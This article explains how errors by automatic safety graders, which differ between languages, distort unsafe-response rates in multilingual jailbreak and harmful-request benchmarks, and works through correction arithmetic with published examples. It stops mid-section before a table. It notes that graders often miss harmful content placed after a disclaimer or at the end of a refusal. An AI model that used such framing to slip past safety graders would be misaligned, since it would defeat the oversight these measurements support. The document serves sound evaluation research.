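# Correcting unsafe-response rates for grader errors that differ between languages

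## What an automatic grader's unsafe-response rate measures

A multilingual safety test gives a language model the same requests in several languages and measures how often it responds unsafely, for instance by explaining how to commit a crime. The result is usually one percentage per language, which developers, researchers and government institutes compare to judge whether the model's safety training works as well in Swahili, for example, as in English. In most of these tests, a second AI system, the grader, marks each response safe or unsafe, and people read only a minority of the responses. The published percentage is the share that the grader marked unsafe.

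Automatic graders may make more mistakes, or different ones, in some languages than in others. When they do, the difference between two languages' unsafe-response rates reflects both the model's behavior and the grader's errors. Researchers can separate the two by using human labels on a sample of responses in each language and arithmetic that epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests.

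### From prompts to a percentage

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, took 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of requests for harmful behavior, and machine-translated them from English into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, responded in all six languages. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the responses. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 copyright prompts, leaving 75 per language, because the model could not write fluent Yoruba song lyrics whether or not it was willing to. The grader flagged none of the English responses and between five (Tagalog, 6.7%) and eight (Swahili and Bengali, 10.7%) in each of the other languages. Across those five languages it flagged 35 of 375 responses (9.3%), a significantly higher rate than in English (one-sided Fisher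 exact test, p = 0.0013).

The significance test assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. Gaikwad checked the translations: keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed moved the rates by at most 2.4 points. Gaikwad acknowledges that there was no such check on the grader. One of the highest figures, 24% on a subset of the Yoruba prompts, rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker has verified. Even if the model never responded unsafely, a grader that wrongly flagged about one in eleven safe responses in the five languages, and none in English, would produce much the same results. Nothing suggests that this happened, but it would be consistent with the published numbers.

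Larger tests follow the same steps with better materials. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) started from 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, and ten models produced 60,000 responses. GPT-4o graded every response as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The unsafe rate depends on how the ambiguous responses are counted. GPT-4o marked 18.7% of the responses unsafe, and the figure rises to 31.1% if ambiguous ones are included. The human labels have to treat ambiguous responses the same way, or a difference in definitions will look like grader error.

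Checking every response by hand is rarely practical. For IndicSafe, 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 responses, 5% of the total and about 250 per language. The MLCommons safety benchmark has 12,000 prompts in its official English set alone. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduces the benchmark, gives two reasons for automatic grading: human evaluation of every response does not scale, and repeatable human judgments are hard to get. Human labels also apply only to one model's responses, so the labeling must be repeated for each new version.

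Some tests do have people review the responses, but this takes a large organization. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government institutes and offices from several continents, covering ten languages and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Each institute annotated one to three languages, and the human label overrode the automatic grader's when the two disagreed. Even so, most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

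The usual compromise is therefore to combine a large test set of n responses labeled only by the grader with a much smaller validation sample of m responses labeled by both the grader and a human. For each IndicSafe language, n is 5,000 and m is about 250. Gaikwad's test has n = 75 and m = 0.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a test yields 1,000 responses in Language A and that people have labeled all of them. A false positive is a safe response that the grader flagged as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe response that it missed.

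| Language A | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 180 true positives (TP) | 80 false positives (FP) | 260 |
| Grader: safe | 20 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true unsafe rate, θ, is the share of responses that humans label unsafe, which here is 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The flagged rate, p, is the share that the grader marks unsafe, which here is 260 of 1,000, or 26%. Most benchmarks publish p. A reader who mistakes p for θ would overestimate the true unsafe rate here by six percentage points.

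The grader's sensitivity (Se), called recall in machine-learning papers, is the probability that it flags a truly unsafe response, here 180/200 = 0.90. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it does not flag a truly safe response, here 720/800 = 0.90. Each is a proportion within one column of the table, so estimating Se requires responses that humans have labeled unsafe, and estimating Sp requires responses they have labeled safe.

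Youden's J combines sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) as Se + Sp − 1. In Language A it is 0.80. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that ignored the text and flagged 30% of responses at random would have Se = 0.30 and Sp = 0.70, so J = 0, and its flagged rate would be 30% however many responses were unsafe. Some papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of Se and Sp. J is twice that value minus one.

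All of these definitions treat the human label as the truth. This is a convention, since annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, but counting errors requires some reference.

### Precision changes with the unsafe rate

Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. In Language A it is 180/260, or 0.69. It has the same numerator as sensitivity, but it conditions on the grader's verdict, whereas Se and Sp condition on the truth. Precision therefore falls when unsafe responses become rarer, even if Se and Sp stay the same.

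If Se and Sp stay at 0.90 but only 50 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, the grader catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. Precision falls from 0.69 to 45/140, or 0.32. Altman and Bland (1994) made the same point with liver scans in *Diagnostic tests 2*. In a study where three quarters of the patients had abnormal livers, 88% of those with abnormal scans had the abnormality. If the same scan were used where only one quarter of patients had it, the figure would be 45%.

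A grader with a precision of 0.69 in one language and 0.32 in another may work equally well in both, because precision also falls when the model gives fewer unsafe responses. Sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can stay the same when the unsafe rate changes, provided the truly unsafe responses remain similar in kind and so do the truly safe ones. A batch with many borderline cases can lower both Se and Sp.

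The distinction matters when reading published validations, because many of them give precision and recall but not specificity. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), for example, tests automatic graders on 400 Japanese cases, on the ground that manual labeling is costly and slow, and summarizes them by precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Specificity is recoverable from such figures if the unsafe share θ of the validation sample is known:

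Sp = 1 − [Se × θ × (1 − precision)] / [precision × (1 − θ)]

With Language A's values (Se = 0.90, θ = 0.20, precision = 180/260) this gives back 0.90.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Language B also has 1,000 responses, of which 200 are truly unsafe. The same grader misses more of the unsafe responses here but wrongly flags fewer of the safe ones.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
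| TP / FP / FN / TN | 180 / 80 / 20 / 720 | 140 / 40 / 60 / 760 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True unsafe rate θ | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged rate p | 26% | 18% |

The language gap is the unsafe rate in one language minus the rate in the other. The true gap between A and B is zero, but the flagged gap is eight points. The grader is right on exactly 900 of 1,000 responses in each language, so checking only its accuracy would not reveal this error.

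Accuracy depends on the total number of errors, FP + FN. False positives and false negatives partly cancel in the unsafe-response rate, so its error depends on their difference, p − θ = (FP − FN)/n. In Language A, this is (80 − 20)/1,000, so the rate is six percentage points too high. In Language B, it is (40 − 60)/1,000, so the rate is two percentage points too low.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a real example of this, comparing prompts instead of languages. The study measures how often models make unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. It checks an automatic scorer on 48 responses under each of six prompts. Under two of the prompts, the scorer agreed with the reference label on 44 of 48 responses. Under one, it made one false positive and three false negatives, which put the rate 4.2 points too low. Under the other,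 it made three false positives and one false negative, which put the rate 4.2 points too high. The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, and with only four errors under each prompt, the difference could well be chance. Still, the example shows that an accuracy of 92% does not determine whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

F1 and Cohen's kappa do not show the direction of the error in an unsafe-response rate. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives leaves it unchanged, while the error in the rate changes sign. The swap also leaves Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, unchanged because it treats the grader and the human as interchangeable raters. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report a kappa of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and their annotators. That is useful evidence that the grader tracks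 human judgment, but it does not show whether 18.7% is too high or too low in any language.

A grader that makes many mistakes can still produce a nearly correct rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an automatic grader that made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly canceled out, so the 24 mistakes shifted the rate by only four points. The same grader could shift the rate more on a set of responses with a different share of positives.

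J is better suited to choosing a grader, though it does not give the size of the error in the rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. The first catches 63 of the violations but wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses, while the second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has higher J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues prefer the first because, when a grader's Se and Sp are the same for two models, J is the fraction of the true difference between the models that remains in their flagged rates. But the first grader reports a rate of 19.6% and the second 11.6%, when the true rate is 8.3%, so the raw percentage is closer to the truth with the grader that has the lower J. It is also doubtful that Se and Sp stay the same between languages,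 as this use of J requires.

### The origin in screening tests

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A cheap screening test gets some results wrong, so the share of people who test positive differs from the share who have the disease. A response corresponds exactly to a person, an unsafe response to a person with the disease, the human label to the definitive diagnosis, and θ to the prevalence. Crayton traces the harder version of the problem, in which a test errs differently in the groups being compared, to work by Bross in 1954.

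Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction, which recovers θ from p, Se and Sp, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the abstract, they call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. According to Edwards, Zivich and colleagues in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), Rogan and Gladen also argued that a procedure should be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, which requires J to be above zero.

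Edwards and colleagues show how much the adjustment can matter when the condition is rare. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, because even a 3% false-positive rate produces many of the positives when few people are infected. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because specificity was measured on only 32 uninfected people.

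Researchers began applying the correction to language-model graders in 2025 and 2026. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first version 2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed using it routinely when reporting results, with confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compare it with newer estimators. In an applied study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of review items are similar, then corrects the resulting rates using a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 from a human-labeled set.

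Readers who borrow formulas or numbers from this literature need to check which class is positive. Lee and colleagues count correct responses as positive, and Vij and colleagues report the share of acceptable responses, where acceptable covers relevance as well as safety. When the positive class is the good outcome, its sensitivity is the specificity for unsafe responses, and vice versa, while J stays the same. Its precision is the share of unflagged responses that are truly safe, and a rate of good responses has to be subtracted from one to get the rate of bad ones.

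## How unequal grader errors create, hide or reverse a gap between languages

Counting false positives and false negatives shows how far a flagged rate is from the true unsafe rate, but only for responses that people have labeled. An equation in Se, Sp and θ gives the flagged rate for any grader and model. Writing it out for two languages shows how a grader with unequal errors can create a false gap between them, hide a real one, or make the less safe language look safer.

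### The flagged-rate equation

The responses that a grader flags are a mixture of unsafe ones that it catches and safe ones that it flags by mistake. Unsafe responses make up a share θ of the total, and the grader catches a fraction Se of them, so they contribute Se × θ to the flagged rate. Safe responses make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two contributions gives

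p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = J·θ + (1 − Sp)

The flagged rate is a linear function of the true unsafe rate. It equals 1 − Sp, the grader's false-positive rate, if the model never responds unsafely, and Se if it always does. Each additional percentage point of truly unsafe responses adds J percentage points to the flagged rate.

The equation is exact when Se and Sp are the grader's actual rates on the responses in the test. When they are long-run probabilities, the equation gives the average flagged rate over many tests, and the rate in any one test will be somewhat higher or lower.

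### When the flagged rate is too high or too low

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the error in the flagged rate:

p − θ = (1 − Sp)(1 − θ) − (1 − Se)θ

The first term is the share of responses that are false positives and the second is the share that are false negatives. They are equal when

θ = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp)

Below this threshold, the flagged rate is too high because there are many safe responses to flag by mistake and few unsafe ones to miss. Above it, the flagged rate is too low.

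Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, work through a diagnostic test with Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9, for which the threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The test is positive for 16% of patients when 10% have the disease, and for 25% when 25% have it. Lee and colleagues use the same two error rates for a language-model grader but count correct answers as positive, so their threshold is 75% correct, or 25% incorrect.

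To compare languages, the equation can be rewritten as p − θ* = J(θ − θ*), where θ* is the threshold. If the grader does better than chance, the flagged rate p lies between the true rate θ and the threshold, and J is the flagged rate's distance from the threshold as a fraction of the true rate's distance. Two languages with the same grader errors have the same threshold, so their flagged rates shift toward the same point and stay in the right order. If the errors differ, the thresholds usually differ too, and the order can change.

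### A gap where none exists

Suppose the grader has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98 in Language A but Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90 in Language B. These values replace the ones in the earlier tables. The model responds unsafely 10% of the time in both languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate θ | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.70 |
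| True positives per 1,000 responses | 90 | 80 |
| False positives per 1,000 responses | 18 | 90 |
| Flagged rate p | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Threshold θ* | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The flagged gap is 6.2 percentage points, but the true gap is zero. The grader catches ten fewer unsafe responses per 1,000 in B, which alone would make B look slightly safer. But it also wrongly flags 72 more safe responses per 1,000 in B, so B's flagged total is 62 per 1,000 higher.

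A significance test would not reveal the problem, because it treats the grader's verdicts as correct. With 1,000 responses in each language, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference between two proportions is about 3.2 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero.

A larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 10,000 responses per language, the interval narrows to between 5.2 and 7.2 points. More responses reduce random error but not systematic error, which the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes as error that would remain in an infinitely large study.

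Equal J in both languages does not rule out a false gap either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two AI systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The grader nevertheless reports average success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply Se = 0.76 and Sp = 0.84 for the first system and Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.70 for the second, so J is 0.60 for both. The lines relating reported rates to true rates have the same slope but different starting points, and that difference accounts for the whole 14-point gap.

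### Hidden and reversed gaps

Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. Suppose the model responds unsafely 20% of the time in B and 10% in A, but the grader has Se = 0.50 and Sp = 0.99 in B. A grader that marks most text it cannot interpret as "safe" might have errors like these. The flagged rate in B is then 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 10.8%, the same as in A, so the published table would show the two languages as equally safe.

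If the grader's sensitivity in B is 0.40 instead, the flagged rate there falls to 8.8%. B now looks two points safer than A, although its true unsafe rate is ten points higher. With 1,000 responses per language, the 95% interval for this gap would include zero. With 5,000, the number per language in IndicSafe, it would run from about −3.2 to −0.8 points, so the difference would be statistically significant but in the wrong direction.

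### Splitting the flagged gap into three parts

To see how much of a flagged gap comes from the model and how much from the grader, imagine that the grader made errors in B at the same rates as in A. Its flagged rate in B would be J_A·θ_B + (1 − Sp_A), which differs from the flagged rate in A by J_A(θ_B − θ_A). Switching to the grader's real error rates in B then changes the flagged rate by θ_B(Se_B − Se_A) through the unsafe responses and by −(1 − θ_B)(Sp_B − Sp_A) through the safe ones. Together,

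p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − θ_B)(Sp_B − Sp_A)

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage, the second is the effect of unequal sensitivity, and the third is the effect of unequal specificity. The third has a minus sign because lower specificity means more false positives. In the table below, Language A always has θ = 10%, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98.

| Percentage points | No true gap | Hidden gap | Reversed gap |
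|---|---|---|---|
| θ, Se and Sp in B | 10%, 0.80, 0.90 | 20%, 0.50, 0.99 | 20%, 0.40, 0.99 |
| True gap (B − A) | 0.0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| True gap after shrinkage | 0.0 | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Effect of unequal sensitivity | −1.0 | −8.0 | −10.0 |
| Effect of unequal specificity | +7.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Flagged gap (B − A) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The choice of baseline language can change the parts but not their sum. In the hidden case, using B's error rates as the baseline gives parts of +4.9, −4.0 and −0.9 points, which also add up to zero. Saying that a certain percentage of a gap "comes from the grader" without naming the baseline is therefore misleading. Both baselines give the same parts when the true rates are equal. An analyst can also solve the equation for the difference in grader errors that would explain an observed gap.

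Real graders can reverse a gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports an example that compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. A third model, Mistral Large, graded each answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the final choice, and marked 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's as correct. Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points became a deficit of 12.7 points, with a 95% interval for the difference from −17.3 to −7.9.

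In this application of the decomposition, wrong answers count as positive, Gemma is A and Qwen is B. The grader had similar sensitivity for the two models, 0.35 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen, but its specificity was 0.75 for Gemma and 0.99 for Qwen, so it rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. The three terms are about +0.5, +1.3 and −17.4 points, so unequal specificity accounts for the whole reversal. They sum to −15.6 rather than −12.7 because the error rates come from a separate third of the questions.

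On law questions, the same grader measured a gap of 2.5 points against a true gap of 2.6, even though it overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. J was only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so if the grader's error rates had been the same for both models, the measured gap would have been less than half a point. The error rates happened to differ in a way that made up the rest. An accurate gap is therefore weak evidence that the two rates behind it are accurate.

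### Why specificity matters most when unsafe responses are rare

The decomposition multiplies a difference in sensitivity by θ and a difference in specificity by 1 − θ, so the two differences count equally when half of the responses are unsafe. At θ = 10%, a one-point difference in specificity counts nine times as much as a one-point difference in sensitivity, and at θ = 2% it counts 49 times as much.

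Suppose that 2% of responses are unsafe and that the grader has Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95. Out of 1,000 responses, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49. The flagged rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only about 27% of the flags are correct. Now compare other languages in which the true rate is also 2%:

- If specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the flagged rate is 2.8%, which creates a gap of 3.9 points.
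- If sensitivity is 0.50 instead of 0.90, the flagged rate is 5.9%, which creates a gap of only 0.8 points.

A four-point difference in specificity between languages therefore distorts the gap in flagged rates about five times as much as a forty-point difference in sensitivity. A grader can miss nearly half of the unsafe responses in one language without changing that gap much, although those misses would matter a great deal to anyone using the grader as a filter.

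A specificity of 0.95 is not unusually low, since the safety grader that Collot and colleagues prefer has one of 0.85. Statisticians have seen the same pattern in medical screening. In *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, Goldberg (1975) examined realistic error rates in comparisons of two groups and found that false-positive rates, and especially the difference between the groups' rates, caused most of the bias.

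The safe responses in a validation sample deserve as much attention as the unsafe ones. When comparing low unsafe-response rates, it matters more how often the grader flags harmless text in a less widely spoken language than how often it misses harmful text in that language, even though a miss seems the more serious mistake.

### Equal errors shrink a gap but do not reverse it

If Se and Sp are the same in both languages, the last two terms of the decomposition vanish:

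p_B − p_A = J(θ_B − θ_A)

The flagged gap is the true gap multiplied by J. When J is positive, the flagged gap has the right sign and is never larger than the true gap. If J is zero, the two flagged rates are equal however the model behaves. If J is negative, every gap is reversed.

Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential when the probability of error is the same in the groups being compared. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, give the formula for disease rates in two populations and credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb. They note that the observed difference has the same direction as the true one if both error rates are below one half. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the direction is preserved whenever J is positive, which only requires the two error rates to add up to less than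 one.

Mistakes in assigning people to groups shrink the measured difference further. If the two groups are the same size and every error rate is 10%, only 64% of the true difference remains, compared with 80% when the groups are correct. Multilingual tests largely avoid this problem because the tester chooses the language of each prompt.

Shrinkage still matters because smaller gaps are harder to detect. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, and the grader has Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.90 in both languages, then J is 0.50 and the flagged rates are 15% and 20%. With perfect labels, about 200 responses per language would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With this grader, it would take about 900 per language. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore be due to a weak grader rather than a model that behaves consistently across languages.

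The guarantee about direction also applies to averages, so a single small test can still violate it. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated studies that misrecorded who had been exposed to a risk, with the same error probabilities for sick and healthy people. In one setting, the disease affected 1% of unexposed people, exposure made it 1.5 times as common, and sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8. The average estimate was 1.28, below the true 1.5, as the rule predicts. But 19% of the simulated studies overestimated the effect, and 9% put it in the wrong direction. The errors here were in the exposure, not the outcome, but sampling variation affects gaps between flagged rates in the same way.

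### What happens to ratios

Some comparisons use ratios, as in "twice as likely to respond unsafely in Language B". With equal errors, the flagged ratio is

p_B / p_A = (J·θ_B + 1 − Sp) / (J·θ_A + 1 − Sp)

False positives add the same amount, 1 − Sp, to the numerator and denominator of the ratio, which moves it toward one. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, a paper on errors in matching medical records, gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5%. If Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.95 in both groups, the observed rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.46.

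The distortion is greater when both true rates are low. With the same error rates, true rates of 2% and 0.5% differ by a factor of four, but the flagged rates differ by a factor of about 1.24.

If specificity is perfect, the added term disappears and J equals Se. If the grader also misses the same fraction of unsafe responses in each language, Se cancels out of the ratio of unsafe-response rates, so the ratio is correct even if that fraction is large. The measured difference between the rates is still the true difference multiplied by Se, so an analyst with a very specific but insensitive grader can trust the ratio more than the difference. Similarly, ratios of safe-response rates are correct if the grader catches every unsafe response and has the same specificity in each language.

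Specificity has to be nearly perfect for this to help. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations of the odds ratio, which is close to the ratio of rates when infections are rare. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the median estimate was within 3% of the true value. With a specificity of 0.99, it was 8% to 38% too high, depending on the scenario, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

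When grader errors differ between languages, the flagged ratio no longer tends toward 1. With perfect specificity, it equals the true ratio multiplied by Se_B/Se_A, so it can be higher or lower than the true ratio. In the running example, the flagged ratio is 17.0/10.8, or 1.57. A reader would conclude that the model is 57% more likely to respond unsafely in B, when it is equally likely in both languages.

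### Why equal errors are a poor default assumption

Misclassification is differential when the probability of error differs between groups. A textbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of women who work night shifts. If they are less likely to attend breast cancer screening, their cancers go undiagnosed more often, and a study that counts diagnoses will understate their risk relative to other women's. The spurious, hidden and reversed gaps above are all cases of differential misclassification, with languages as the groups.

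Bross noted in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954) that doctors mainly miss real cases of some diseases, while for others they also diagnose the disease in people who have a different illness with similar symptoms. A grader could also make both kinds of mistake, at rates that differ between languages. For example, it might miss unsafe content in unfamiliar slang or flag a refusal that repeats the harmful request.

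A grader given the same instructions for every language can still have different error rates across languages, because its chance of making a mistake also depends on the text. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of attacks on chatbots in which two automatic graders frequently marked one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They also cite evidence that incoherent or invented answers can trigger false positives. If a model writes less coherently in one language than in another, these false positives could lower the grader's specificity in that language.

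High overall accuracy does little to prevent false findings. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) examines Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier that had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79 on a set of online comments. When the analysis used the classifier's labels as the outcome, it found a small negative relationship between a comment's toxicity and its number of likes, but this was a false discovery caused by the classifier's errors. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that some published improvements in language models may reflect grader errors rather than better performance.

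A small difference in grader errors between languages can reverse the gap in unsafe-response rates. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 in both languages, and its specificity is 0.95 in A and 0.97 in B. If the true unsafe rates are 2% in A and 4% in B, the flagged rates are 6.7% and 6.5%. The model is twice as likely to respond unsafely in B, but the two-point difference in specificity makes B look slightly safer.

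Ruling out such a small difference takes a lot of human labeling. Goldstein and colleagues observe that validation studies are expensive and therefore usually small, which leaves Se and Sp highly uncertain in each group. They conclude that, given this uncertainty, differential misclassification is the most defensible starting assumption, and they advise against guessing the direction of the bias.

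## How much grader errors differ between languages

Researchers have checked automatic graders against human labels in more than twenty languages, and agreement varies widely between languages. In one test of six African languages, agreement differed by 23 percentage points between the best and worst. Most of these studies publish only one or two summary figures per language, which is rarely enough to calculate both sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). The figures do narrow the range of possible values, and in a few cases they can be combined to show more than the studies report.

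### What a discrepancy rate allows

Vij and colleagues describe a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using a third, unnamed model as the grader. Annotators disagreed with the grader in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay the figure was 5% or less.

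If all of these cases concern whether a response is safe, the discrepancy rate is d = (FP + FN)/n. The error in the flagged rate is (FP − FN)/n, which ranges from −d if every mistake is a miss (FN) to +d if every mistake is a false flag (FP). At the Japanese discrepancy rate, the flagged rate could be 18.9 points too low, 18.9 points too high, or exactly right.

The limit on the error in a gap between two languages is the sum of the limits for each language. In the running example, the grader misses 10 unsafe responses per 1,000 in Language A and wrongly flags 18 safe ones, so d is 2.8%. In Language B it misses 20 and wrongly flags 90, so d is 11%. The true gap is zero, but someone who knew only the two values of d and the flagged gap of 6.2 points could conclude that it lies between −7.6 and +20.0 points.

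A low discrepancy rate d is therefore more informative than a high one. If d is 2% in both languages, grader error cannot explain a ten-point gap in the validated responses. If d is 15%, the grader's bias may be large or zero.

Annotators in the joint exercise judged both whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, but only the first judgment affects an unsafe rate. The French team reports that humans and the grader agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three prompt sets. The headline French figure of 8.3% looks much more like the rate of disagreement about refusals. If so, the grader's error in the French unsafe rate is at most three points.

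The overall Japanese disagreement rate of 18.9% may likewise include disagreements about refusal as well as acceptability. On 800 responses to one prompt set, the grader and the annotators disagreed about acceptability 59 times (7.4%) and about refusal 159 times (19.9%). If the overall rate covers acceptability alone, they must have disagreed on about a third of the remaining responses. That is possible, because most of those were responses to jailbreak prompts, which had the most disagreements in every non-English language where they were tested.

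### Sensitivity and specificity in Japanese

The Japanese team published full counts for those 800 responses, 400 from each model, so both error rates can be calculated. Here "unsafe" means the annotators marked the response unacceptable.

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by human label | 81 of 400 | 30 of 400 |
| Unsafe responses that the grader flagged | 41 | 11 |
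| Safe responses that the grader flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Sensitivity | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True unsafe rate | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Flagged rate | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The grader missed more than half of the unsafe responses overall and never flagged a safe one. The flagged rate is therefore too low by the full discrepancy rate, about 10 percentage points for Model 1 and 5 for Model 2. A Japanese result based on this grader alone would have put both models' unsafe-response rates at no more than half of what the annotators found.

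The perfect specificity is somewhat suspect because the annotators could see the grader's verdict and which model had written each response. The Japanese team recommends hiding both in future. Seeing the verdict may lead annotators to agree with the grader too often, which would make it look more accurate than it is. They may accept "unacceptable" for a borderline response, or let a harmful response through because it was marked "acceptable", which would hide some of the grader's misses.

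No other language in the exercise has a published table like this, but the teams' comments suggest that the grader's errors did not always go in the same direction. In Kiswahili it marked some safe responses as unsafe. One of them answered a question about a hacked tax account by explaining how to view the account's transactions, which was unhelpful but harmless. In Farsi it erred in both directions. It accepted a ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name. It also missed harmful details at the end of some Farsi refusals, such as advice to use messaging apps to pass on secret information.

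The most common cause of disagreement was responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The grader often marked these as safe. Vij and colleagues saw models respond this way in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among other languages. If a model tends to comply openly in one language but after a disclaimer in another, the grader will catch fewer of its unsafe responses in the second language, even if the grader processes both languages equally well.

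Models also don't always respond in the language of the prompt. One of the two models responded in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. With Cantonese prompts, one model responded entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time. A grader's error rate for Telugu may therefore mostly reflect how it grades English text from a model that misunderstood a Telugu question. The rate is still the right one for correcting that model's results, but it may not apply to a model that responds in Telugu.

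### Agreement in six African languages

The joint exercise ran up to February 2025, so its grader is old by current standards. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *TukaBench*, a set of harmful requests in seven African languages. To check their grader, GPT-4.1, they took five models' responses to the same 50 prompts in six of the languages, 1,500 responses in all. Three native speakers labeled each response as refused, jailbroken (the model did what was asked) or deflected (an off-target response, often because the model had not understood), and the majority label became the reference. They also tried two newer graders, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5.

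The first three numeric columns below show how often each grader chose the same label as the human majority. The last two show rates of jailbroken responses for the four models with complete results (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-3.2). The rate based on GPT-4.1's labels covers all 543 harmful prompts that were fully in the African language, and the rate based on human labels covers the 50 validation prompts.

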